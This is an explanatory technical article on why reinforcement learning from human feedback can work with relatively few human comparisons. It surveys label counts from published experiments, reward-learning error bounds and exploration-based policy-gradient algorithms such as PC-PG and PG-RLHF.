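# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback can work with few labels, and what exploration contributes

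## How much human feedback does RLHF use, and what is learned from it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a computer system towards a goal that people can recognise when they see it but cannot write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward in future. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the number. In chess the rule is obvious. Nobody has a comparable rule for a good summary of an article or for a robot's backflip, and a clumsy rule tends to produce behaviour that scores well and pleases no one. RLHF fits the rule to human judgements instead. The procedure has three steps:

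1. The system produces behaviour, for instance video clips of a simulated robot or several answers to one question.
2. People compare the results two at a time and mark the better one.
3. A program fits a reward model, which is a function that scores behaviour, to those judgements, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the system to score highly on it.

Developers often repeat this loop. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call the procedure offline if people supply all the comparisons before policy training starts, and online if they keep supplying them while the system changes.

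The second and third steps involve very different amounts of data. A training run may generate millions of pieces of behaviour, while people judge only a few thousand to some tens of thousands of them. It is well established that this works in practice, but in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) found only limited theoretical justification for it.

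### States, actions and policies

In the theory, a state is the situation a learning system is in, and an action is what the system does there. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states and actions. Each step has a reward, which nobody observes directly in RLHF. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from running it.

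For language models, the reinforcement learning problem usually has a single step. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends there. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The model responds to a random customer prompt, and the reward model returns one score. One can also count every token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) does so inside the training algorithm, although the reward arrives only for the finished summary. This choice changes how many samples a run appears to use.

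### From comparisons to a reward

To turn judgements into scores one needs an assumption about how people judge. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a 50% preference, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, people can contradict themselves and each other, most often when two behaviours are nearly equal. For longer behaviour, such as a clip of a robot, r(A) is the sum of the rewards at all the steps in the clip. The viewer judges the clip as a whole and doesn't identify which moment decided the judgment.

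Maximum likelihood fitting then picks the reward function under which the judgements people gave are most probable. In practice, a program minimises the sum, over all comparisons, of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. Suppose 100 people compare the same two summaries and 73 choose A. The likelihood peaks at a reward difference of log(73/27), or 0.99, with a standard error of about 0.23. Halving that error would take 400 judgements. Collecting this many judgements for every pair would be impractical with millions of responses. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per pair and relied on a neural network to apply what it learned from one pair to others.

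Comparisons determine the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, but not their absolute level. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to that prompt would leave the differences, and therefore the predicted preferences, unchanged. The absolute level isn't needed to train the policy, which only has to choose among responses to the same prompt.

Human judgement is also noisier than the formula suggests. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with each other 73% of the time on one subset.

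With the reward model in hand, the third step looks for a policy with a high expected score. For language models developers normally subtract a penalty, so that the policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt and y the response. The reference policy π_ref is the model from which training starts, the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved away from it, and the KL weight λ sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 and gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's output, and it keeps that output close to the kind of text on which the reward model had learned.

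### Two costs, and two measures of success

The human feedback RLHF needs has to be counted separately from its interactions with the environment. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) defines sample complexity as the number of those interactions and query complexity as the number of calls on human evaluators. For a language model, an interaction is a generated response, whether or not anyone reads it.

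Both numbers depend on the target, which is usually an epsilon-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is within epsilon of the best achievable. Because the data are random, theorems guarantee such a policy only with high probability. The other common measure is regret, the total value lost along the way compared with using the best policy from the start. A system that falls 0.1 short in each of 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100. An algorithm can have large regret because it uses poor policies for a long time in order to learn, and still produce an excellent policy at the end.

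### Under one per cent

The standard reference, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), trained simulated robots and Atari players without access to the true reward. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to decide. A reward model learned from their answers while the policy trained on the reward model's current scores. On the eight robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Teaching a backflip, which had no reward function, took 900 comparisons, which the authors supplied in less than an hour.

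The Atari runs in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used 5,500 human comparisons over 50 million timesteps. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 timesteps, so people saw at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the total. This is consistent with the paper's statement that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the interactions of the agent (the system being trained). People made about one comparison per 9,000 timesteps. The paper's estimate of the overall saving, roughly three orders of magnitude, lies between these two measures. The paper also estimates that one Atari run cost about 25 dollars in computing and 36 dollars in human labour at the US minimum wage, so cutting the number of labels much further would have saved little.

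The Atari results were less uniform than the robotics ones. With simulated labels, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, but never on Breakout or Space Invaders. With real human labels, it failed to clear the first level of Qbert. Each result with human labels also rests on a single run. The same number of labels can produce quite different results depending on when they are collected. When the researchers gathered all the simulated comparisons at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies. The researchers also tried to pick the most informative pairs for people to judge, but this impaired performance on some tasks.

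In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended this work to language models. They trained a model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts, and asked people to choose the best of four responses. Stiennon and colleagues then returned to summaries with larger models and supervised the labellers more closely. All of these figures are old, but they are unusually well documented.

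| Experiment | Human judgements | Samples in policy training | Judgements per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 | 50 million timesteps | 0.011 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 | 2 million responses | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 | 2 million responses | 3 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 64,832 | 1 million responses | 6.5 |

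The share of human judgements rises almost six-hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. Much of that rise comes from the difference in units. A response in the style task has 24 tokens, so two million responses contain 48 million tokens, and 5,000 judgements amount to 0.01 per 100 tokens, practically the Atari figure. However, the difference between the style task and the summaries is real. After 5,000 judgements, people preferred the style-trained models to the starting model in 86 to 88% of cases, and 20,000 judgements brought no clear gain. For summaries, 60,000 judgements produced a model that mostly copied sentences from the source, and labellers did not prefer it to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. With a similar number of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues obtained summaries that people preferred to human-written ones, which suggests that model size and label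 quality matter at least as much as the number of labels.

Even the number is less certain than it looks. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a reanalysis of the data that Stiennon and colleagues released, counts 92,842 comparisons in the training split after exclusions. With that count, the last row would be 9.3.

### Label counts for general assistants

A general assistant has to handle a much wider range of tasks than a summariser, and the number of labels grew accordingly. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 training prompts. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the reward model trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent, and when the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The reinforcement-learning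 stage used 31,144 prompts without human labels, slightly fewer than the number of prompts with human rankings, so InstructGPT did not use few labels when measured by prompts. Any reduction in human labelling came from the number of responses that the model could generate and have scored without a person reading them.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an Anthropic assistant trained using 162,000 human comparisons in three batches: 86,000 on outputs of early models, 54,000 on outputs that an existing reward model had preselected, and 22,000 on outputs of models already trained with RLHF.

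Language models now supply many of the labels, so a large preference dataset in 2026 is not evidence of a large human effort. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of stylistic habits in research papers, examines four open preference datasets that developers have used for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 pairs in the mixture for Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. Humans labeled the other two sets, which are much smaller, with 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and 22,000 from HelpSteer3. By these counts, the AI-labeled sets have about eleven times as many pairs in total. The true gap is somewhat narrower, because the human counts leave out ties and the HelpSteer3 count covers only its English general and science subsets.

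People are still collecting human preferences on a large scale. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the French government service of the same name had gathered 250,000 preference votes from the public by February 2026, and that about 89% of its data was in French. These votes are available as training data, so their total doesn't measure how many labels any particular model used.

Many current recipes also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using the same Bradley-Terry likelihood. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) documents a recipe with 195,123 examples in its DPO stage and about three million in ordinary supervised training. In basic DPO every training example is a labelled pair, so there is no large pool of unlabelled responses. The ratio of labels to samples can be low only when a separate reward model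 scores new responses.

### What "few" means

"Few labels" can therefore make a relative claim, that people judge a small fraction of what the system generates, or an absolute claim, that a project needs only a modest number of judgements in total. Both were true for Christiano and colleagues. The Anthropic assistant needed 162,000 comparisons, which is a lot to pay for, whatever fraction of the generated text they represent. Training the policy for twice as long on the same reward model halves that fraction without reducing the labelling work. An argument that queries make up a small share of samples, such as the one by Du and colleagues, therefore addresses the relative claim but may not address the absolute one.

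Theorists have put forward four explanations for why RLHF can work with few labels. A reward function can be simpler than the policy that maximises it, in which case fewer observations are needed to learn it. A fitted reward model can score every response in a long series of policy updates without more human labels, which reduces the number of labels per scored response but not the total. Exploration, which means deliberately producing behaviour whose value is still uncertain, can give people the comparisons that matter for finding a good policy. The penalty for moving away from the starting model may also make the learning problem easier, because the best policy under that penalty cannot be too far from the starting model.

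## Why can a reward be learned from fewer comparisons than a policy needs samples?

To choose a good policy, an algorithm needs to know what its actions lead to and how much people like the results. It observes the consequences of its actions every time it runs, without human labels, so people have to supply only the reward. If the reward has a simple form, a modest number of comparisons can be enough to learn it, even when the consequences take millions of samples to learn.

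Theorists usually make this precise with a linear reward. Each action in each state has a list of d known features, written φ(s, a), and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

A policy's value is then the same weighted sum, applied to the total of each feature it collects on average. Only the weights depend on people. The totals depend on the environment and the policy, and unlabelled experience is enough to estimate them.

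Suppose a delivery robot works on a floor with 400 positions and can move in four directions. It has 1,600 combinations of position and move to learn about, and on a slippery floor it may have to try each one many times. If its owners care only about parcels delivered, collisions and time, which can be measured directly, their comparisons only have to determine three weights, one for each.

Language models are a less clear case. When the whole response counts as one action, there are no transitions to learn. Training uses the unlabelled samples to find responses that the reward model scores highly and to adjust the network until it produces them. How much labelling this saves depends on how hard it is to find those responses.

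### How the error falls with the number of comparisons

The basic error bound comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume a linear reward, known features and the Bradley-Terry model, and they fit the weights by maximum likelihood. Let n be the number of comparisons, θ* the true weights and θ̂ the fitted ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

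‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Here C is a constant, and γ depends on how lopsided the comparisons can be. The formula needs a small extra term if the comparisons don't cover every direction in which the weights can vary.

The left-hand side is a covariance-weighted norm. For each comparison i, let x_i be the difference between the feature lists of the two behaviours. Σ is the average of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ, and ‖v‖_Σ is √(vᵀΣv). The squared norm is therefore the average of ((θ̂ − θ*) · x_i)² over all the comparisons, so the norm measures the typical error in the predicted reward difference on the pairs that people compared. If the two summaries in every pair had the same length, the learned weight on length could be very wrong without changing the norm.

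The √(d/n) term comes from the randomness in people's answers. If the answers matched their underlying probabilities exactly, the slope of the average loss would be zero at the true weights. With n random answers, the slope has a random part whose squared size is about 1/n in each direction, or about d/n across all d directions. The loss has curvature of at least γ, so a slope of size √(d/n) can shift the minimum by at most about √(d/n)/γ.

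The number of comparisons needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of weights. When the two options in each pair are almost equally likely to be preferred, the standard large-sample approximation puts the expected squared error at roughly 4d/n, for d weights and n comparisons. A typical error of 0.1 in a reward difference then takes about 1,200 comparisons for three weights, 40,000 for 100 weights, and 1.6 million for 4,096 weights, a plausible width for the last layer of a language model. Training the policy for longer does not raise these numbers, but they are low only if d is small.

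### Why lopsided comparisons teach little

The constant γ follows from the slope of the logistic function σ. At a reward difference z the slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which equals 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)). This is also the curvature of the loss for one comparison whose reward difference is z. The curvature is 1/4 for an even pair and falls as z moves away from zero in either direction. If no reward difference exceeds L, the curvature never drops below

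γ = 1/(2 + e^L + e^(−L)).

The table shows how quickly this shrinks. The last column gives how many times a single pair must be judged to estimate its reward difference with a standard error of 0.23, which is the precision that 100 judgements give when the difference is about 1.

| Reward difference L | People prefer the worse behaviour | γ | Judgements for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.20 | 100 |
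| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | about 430,000 |

When one behaviour is far better than another, nearly everyone picks it, and they would still pick it if the gap were somewhat larger or smaller. Only the rare judgements that favour the worse behaviour indicate the size of the gap. These occur about once in 150 judgements at a reward difference of 5, and about once in 400 at a difference of 6. A single label is therefore good evidence of which behaviour is better, but estimating the size of the gap takes many labels. The size matters when a policy has to trade off a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

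The bound exaggerates how many more comparisons a larger L requires. Keeping its right-hand side fixed requires n to grow as 1/γ², so raising L from 1 to 5 multiplies the comparisons by about 875, while the count in the table grows only thirtyfold. The proof allows for the maximum possible noise in every label, although the answers to a lopsided comparison hardly vary.

Real comparisons also tend to be far from the worst case. If Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, who agreed 72% of the time, shared one reward and differed only by Bradley-Terry noise, the average curvature would be half their 28% disagreement rate, or 0.14, which is not much below the maximum of 0.25. Published values of γ need checking, because the exponent in Zhu and colleagues' lemma is half the one their proof derives. At L = 5, doubling the exponent increases a factor of 150 to 22,000.

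### Accurate rewards on the wrong pairs

A learned reward can have a small error on the compared pairs and still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare the first two actions n − 1 times and the second and third only once. In that single comparison, they prefer the worse action with a probability of about 27%. When they do, the fitted reward can place both bad actions above both good ones, and a policy that picks the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 1 relative to the best action. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, because all the additional comparisons go to the same uninformative pair.

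Zhu and colleagues address this with pessimism, scoring each policy with the least favourable weights that still fit the data. The two bad actions lose their high score because it rests on one comparison. The fourth action keeps its score because its advantage over the third comes entirely from the feature that n − 1 comparisons have tested. The policy's shortfall then falls as √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

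### Exploring first and asking afterwards

The remaining question is how to obtain comparisons with good coverage in an unknown environment. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that does all its exploring before anyone labels anything:

1. The system explores and learns a model of the transitions.
2. Using that model, the algorithm predicts the average features of every candidate policy. It picks the two policies that differ most in directions that earlier pairs have covered least, updates its record of coverage, and repeats this N times.
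3. The system runs both policies of each pair once in the real environment, which yields N pairs of trajectories.
4. People compare the two trajectories in each pair.
5. A program fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood.
6. The algorithm plans with the learned transitions and the fitted reward, and returns the policy with the highest predicted value.

The choice of pairs never depends on an answer, so all the labellers can work at once, and the same trajectories can serve to learn several different rewards. Zhan and colleagues prove that this yields an epsilon-optimal policy with high probability from a number of labels of order

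κ²d²/ε²,

where κ is 1/γ for the range of total trajectory rewards. The full bound also has the fifth power of the trajectory length and limits on the sizes of features and weights. It contains nothing about the number of states or the difficulty of learning the transitions. One factor of d is the cost of estimating d weights, as in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. The other is the cost of spreading N pairs over d directions so that every policy has adequate coverage.

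An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee collects a label in every round of exploration. Its bound for both labels and trajectory pairs is (|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε², where |S|, |A| and d are the numbers of states, actions and features. The algorithm by Zhan and colleagues needs as many trajectories, but its bound for labels is only κ²d²/ε². With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 features, and ignoring constants, the label bound falls from about 1,003,000/ε² to 2,600/ε² if total rewards vary by at most 1. If they vary by up to 5, it falls only from 3.3 million/ε² to 2.3 million/ε², because the curvature term, κ²d², is much larger. Zhan and colleagues also describe a variant in which people compare single actions, which usually narrows the range.

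When the environment's transitions are also linear in the features, the bound grows as d² for labels and at least as d⁵ for trajectories. The relative saving in labels is large, partly because exploration needs so many trajectories. The theorem limits only the amount of data needed, not the computing time for step 2, which searches over all pairs of policies.

### Supplying rewards only when the answer is uncertain

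Wang and colleagues instead leave exploration to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. An interface between the algorithm and the people keeps one fixed reference trajectory and a set of reward functions that fit all the answers so far. Whenever the algorithm requests a reward for a new trajectory, the interface checks how much the values these functions give it differ. If they are nearly the same, the interface returns a reward without involving anyone. Otherwise, people compare the new trajectory with the reference many times. The interface uses the logistic function to convert the share of wins into a reward difference, then discards the reward functions that don't fit it.

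The reduction works under three conditions. The true reward must be among the candidate functions. The link function, which turns reward differences into preference probabilities, must be known and have a slope of at least α over the whole range of differences. For the Bradley-Terry model, α is again the constant γ. The learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in the rewards, up to size g(ε). The system then needs no more interactions than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the number of queries is of order d²/(α²g(ε)²). The eluder dimension d is roughly the length of the longest series of trajectories in which each one's reward is still uncertain after the answers about the earlier ones. For a linear reward, d is close to the number of weights.

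The condition on the slope rules out perfectly consistent labellers. Suppose a policy can choose between a guaranteed middling outcome and an even gamble between the best outcome, worth 1, and the worst, worth 0. Labellers who always pick the better outcome reveal only the order of the three. The middling outcome could be worth 0.3 or 0.7, and the policy should take it only if it is worth more than the gamble's average of 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of labellers' mistakes shows how far apart the outcomes are in value. Wang and colleagues prove that without a lower limit on the slope, or with an unknown link function, it may be impossible to identify the best policy with any amount of data.

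The number of queries can exceed the number of interactions even if it does not grow with them. Wang and colleagues give the example of an environment with a separate reward for every combination of state and action, where their bounds are H³|S||A|/ε² episodes of length H and H²|S|²|A|²/(α²ε²) queries. With 1,000 combinations, H = 10 and α = 0.2, the bound on queries is 2,500 times the bound on episodes. Such a reward is no simpler than the policy, so there is no reason to expect learning it to take fewer comparisons than the policy needs samples.

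Repeating comparisons is also a practical difficulty. People must judge the same pair on the order of d/(ε₀²α²) times, where ε₀ is the error the interface allows. With d = 10, ε₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, this is about 25,000 times, ignoring constants and logarithms. The answers must also be independent, but a person asked the same question twice will tend to repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues expect that adapting each learning algorithm individually would take fewer queries. Their worked example reduces the dependence on d from cubic to linear, but it requires a comparison in every round, so the number of queries again depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

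### Is the reward simpler than the policy?

These theorems show that a simple reward can be learned from few labels, but not that the rewards people have in mind are simple. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) uses an idea from computer science to argue that they often are. For many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. A completed Sudoku can be checked quickly, for example, while solving it may take a long search. A reward model has to check responses, while a policy has to generate them. If a smaller circuit is enough for checking, there are fewer candidate functions to choose among, so finding the right one should take fewer examples. As evidence, the paper reports that separate reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than the kind of reward function DPO learns, which is built from a policy's own probabilities.

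The analogy is limited because nobody has shown that good condolence letters follow short, exact rules, as Sudoku solutions do. Even if a small circuit exists, training a large network might not find it from few examples.

Comparisons between RLHF and DPO test the idea more directly, because both methods learn from the same labels. In the bounds of *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), RLHF's error grows with the square root of the number of reward parameters, while DPO's grows in proportion to the number of policy parameters. With the best choice of the KL weight λ, both errors shrink as 1/√n, and each grows with the square root of its own parameter count. The bounds then differ only in these counts, so RLHF gains most where the reward has far fewer parameters than the policy.

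*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves such a gap for a task in which only a few features affect the reward. In a matching experiment, the researchers trained one language model with DPO and replaced the output layer of another with a linear layer that returns a score. Learning the score took fewer comparisons than training with DPO. The "true" reward in these experiments was an existing reward model based on GPT-2, which may be easier for a similar network to imitate than human judgement. RLHF loses its advantage when the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward.

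### Pretraining and the effective number of parameters

Reward models for language have millions or billions of parameters, and if d were that large, the linear bound would require an impractical number of labels. Pretraining may already provide most of what a reward model has to learn. Zhu and colleagues take the features from a pretrained model without its last layer, so only the weights of a new last layer remain to be learned. They also suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, so learning those weights may take fewer labels than their number implies.

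Their proof shows how this could help. With a small regularisation constant ρ, the d in the bound stands in for the sum of μ/(μ + ρ) over the eigenvalues μ of Σ. An eigenvalue measures how much the compared pairs differ in one direction, so directions in which they hardly differ add almost nothing to the sum. For example, if there are 4,096 features, and 50 directions have an eigenvalue of 1 while the others have 0.0001, the sum is about 90 when ρ = 0.01. Using the sum instead of d adds an error term to the bound that depends on ρ and the size of the weights. Under the earlier rough formula, having 90 effective weights would reduce the comparisons needed from 1.6 million to about 36,000, which is within the range that real projects have collected.

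A reward may also depend on only a few of the features. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study rewards in which only k of the d weights are nonzero. The best achievable squared error then falls from order d/n to order (k/n) log(d/k). For d = 4,096 and k = 50, this makes the error about 19 times smaller, ignoring constants. They report that methods that favour sparse weights needed fewer samples and improved predictions on both synthetic data and preference data for language models.

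The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. Ziegler and colleagues' style task needed only about 5,000 judgements when starting from a pretrained model, which fits the explanation well, but the task may simply have been easy. The linear theory also assumes fixed features, while actual reward models usually adjust their features during training, as InstructGPT's did. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that does not vanish with more data, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

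### Are comparisons better labels than ratings?

Instead of comparing behaviours, people could rate each one on a scale, which would seem to provide more information per label. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether learning from comparisons needs fewer labels than learning from ratings because comparisons contain less bias.

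Ji and colleagues model ratings in which people distort the true reward but keep the order of options right on average. For example, a harsh rater's average rating might be the square of the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two options with true rewards of 0.1 and 0 then receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0. The gap is a tenth of its true size, so separating the options takes about 100 times as many equally noisy ratings. Ji and colleagues prove that with this distortion the policy's shortfall can fall as slowly as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings, even if the data cover every option equally. With n unbiased Bradley-Terry comparisons, the rate is n^(−1/2). At these rates, cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many ratings, but only 100 times as many comparisons. If the data cover only some of the options, a standard pessimistic algorithm may never reach the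 best policy from ratings, because it underestimates how often extreme ratings occur.

This analysis treats ratings as biased and comparisons as unbiased, so Ji and colleagues also analyse a choice between two options in which the same distortion affects both kinds of label. The ratio of ratings needed to comparisons needed is then below σ²/4, where σ² here measures the noise in the ratings. With average ratings between 0 and 1, comparisons could need fewer labels only if σ² exceeded 4, which would mean very noisy ratings. The advantage of comparisons therefore depends on the assumption that people distort them less than ratings.

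Ji and colleagues cite studies in which people chose accurately among small sets of options. They also infer from the practical success of comparisons that human comparisons are probably less biased. That inference is weak, since comparisons could have succeeded for other reasons, such as larger models or better-trained labellers. The faster rate also has a large constant. Their bound for comparisons contains a term γ that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of state-action combinations. With 100 combinations and rewards between 0 and 1, γ is about 0.000045, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for the number of labels real projects can afford.

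## How does a policy-gradient algorithm combine exploration with few queries?

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the policy's average score. Developers commonly train language models this way, but much of the theory of RLHF concerns other algorithms, such as Zhan and colleagues', which plans with a learned model of the transitions. Du and colleagues analyse a policy-gradient algorithm, PG-RLHF, that explores and collects comparisons as it goes. It builds on PC-PG (policy cover-policy gradient), which Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) developed for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the program observes the true reward.

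### Why a policy gradient can get stuck

A policy gradient learns only from behaviour that the current policy produces. Suppose a robot has to pass ten locked doors in a row. Each door has five buttons, one of which opens it, and a wrong button ends the attempt. The only reward is behind the last door. A robot that presses buttons at random gets there about once in 9.8 million attempts. Until it does, every attempt scores zero, so no small change to the policy appears to improve it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the number of samples that standard policy gradients need can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Asking a human to compare two of these early attempts would not help, because neither would reach the reward.

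The problem becomes much easier if training can start at many points along the corridor. A robot placed in front of the last door finds the reward in one out of five attempts. Earlier work showed that policy gradients can reach the best policy if their starting points cover the states well. But in PC-PG's setting, every attempt must start in the same initial state.

### The policy cover

PC-PG reaches other starting points by keeping all its old policies. The policy cover is the average of how often each of these policies visits each state-action pair. To draw a starting point from the cover, the algorithm picks one old policy at random and runs it from the initial state, stopping after each step with probability 1/H. The current policy then continues from where the old one stopped. If an old policy reliably passes the first three doors, training can begin at the fourth.

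H is the average length of a trajectory, because every trajectory in this setting ends after each step with probability 1/H. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy has a value above H.

The cover also protects against forgetting. A policy that receives bonuses for new behaviour may move to a new region and lose the ability to reach an old one, but the mixture still contains the earlier policy that could reach it. Agarwal and colleagues report experiments in which PC-PG worked but random network distillation, a common way of giving bonuses with neural networks, did not reliably find the best policy.

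### A bonus for unfamiliar features

The cover only represents places that old policies have already reached. To extend it, PC-PG adds an exploration bonus to the reward of poorly covered behaviour. For every old policy the algorithm estimates the average of the matrix φφᵀ, where φ(s, a) is again the list of d features of an action in a state. It then adds up these averages and a small regularising matrix, here the identity, to obtain a covariance matrix Σ_cov. The bonus is

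b(s, a) = H if φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ_cov⁻¹ φ(s, a) ≥ β, and 0 otherwise.

The left side of the inequality measures how unfamiliar the features are, and β is a threshold that the user sets. If every combination of state and action has its own feature, this measure is roughly one over the number of visits to that combination, so the bonus rewards rarely visited combinations.

Suppose there are two features and ten old policies, with H = 10 and β = 0.2. Each old policy takes actions with features (1, 0) 99% of the time and actions with features (0, 1) 1% of the time. The diagonal entries of Σ_cov are then 10 × 0.99 + 1 = 10.9 and 10 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.1, and the other entries are zero.

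| Features of the action | Unfamiliarity | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/10.9 = 0.09 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.64/10.9 + 0.36/1.1 = 0.39 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | 1/1.1 = 0.91 | 10 |

The action in the middle row lies mostly in the familiar direction, but its smaller component in the rare direction is enough to give it the full bonus. If the rare feature appears half the time under later policies, each policy adds 0.5 to the second diagonal entry. After eight such policies the entry is 5.1, the unfamiliarity of (0, 1) falls just below 0.2, and its bonus disappears.

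A state counts as known when none of its actions carries a bonus. In an unknown state, the policy picks at random among the actions that carry a bonus, without trying to estimate which action is best.

The proof depends on the bonus being H, the largest total reward that any policy could expect from a state onwards. A policy that enters an unknown state immediately receives at least as much as the best policy could earn there, so the best policy can have an advantage only in known states, where the algorithm has enough data to make reliable estimates. But the bonus is not real reward, and it can inflate a policy's apparent value by up to H times the share of time that the policy spends on unfamiliar behaviour.

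### The natural policy gradient

Both algorithms use policies in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(w · φ(s, a)), where w is a list of adjustable weights. One update has three steps:

1. The algorithm draws many starting points from the cover, runs the current policy from each, and records the total of rewards and bonuses.
2. It fits a linear function of the features, called the critic, to these totals. The critic's weights are u.
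3. It replaces w by w + ηu, where η is the step size.

In a known state, the third step multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × the action's estimated value), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With η = 0.3 and two equally likely actions with estimated values of 6 and 5, the probability of the higher-valued action rises from 50% to 57% after one update and to 95% after ten, if the estimates stay the same. An ordinary policy gradient barely changes the probability of an action that the policy rarely takes, however good the action is. The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of its weights.

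The algorithm subtracts the first action's bonus from each total before fitting the critic and adds it back afterwards, because the bonus jumps from 0 to H at the threshold and a linear function cannot represent that jump. In a linear MDP, where rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features, the remainder is exactly linear.

For linear MDPs, Agarwal and colleagues prove that PC-PG finds an ε-optimal policy using a number of samples polynomial in H, 1/ε and the effective number of features. This number depends only logarithmically on the number of actions.

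### One phase of PG-RLHF

PG-RLHF keeps the cover, the bonus and the natural gradient, but it has to learn the reward. It works in N phases. In each of them:

1. The algorithm runs its latest policy K times from the initial state and uses the features it visits to update Σ_cov.
2. It adds this policy to the cover.
3. It collects M comparisons. For each one it picks an earlier phase at random, takes the policy that this phase produced, and runs it from a starting point in the cover that the policy trained on. This gives the first trajectory. The second comes from a fixed baseline policy that starts in the initial state. A person marks the better of the two.
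4. A program fits the weights of a linear reward to the M answers by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model.
5. The algorithm freezes the fitted reward and recomputes the bonuses.
6. It makes T natural-gradient updates on the sum of the fitted reward and the bonus. Each update fits the critic with B steps of stochastic gradient descent, and each step takes fresh trajectories.
7. The policy for the next phase is a random mixture of the T policies from these updates.

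The first phase has no earlier policies to choose from, so its comparisons use the starting policy. After the last phase, the algorithm returns a random mixture of the policies from all N phases.

People are involved only in the third step. The whole run uses N(K + 2M + 2TB) trajectories and NM comparisons. Most of the saving comes from freezing the reward, since one batch of M labels is used for T rounds of policy evaluation and improvement. If M and B are about equal, the algorithm makes roughly one query for every T samples.

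The sixth step trains the next policy from starting points in the cover, so the fitted reward has to be accurate on trajectories that begin there. The third step therefore uses trajectories of earlier policies from earlier covers, which are the best available substitutes for the next policy's trajectories. When exploration reaches new regions, new behaviour enters the comparisons one phase later.

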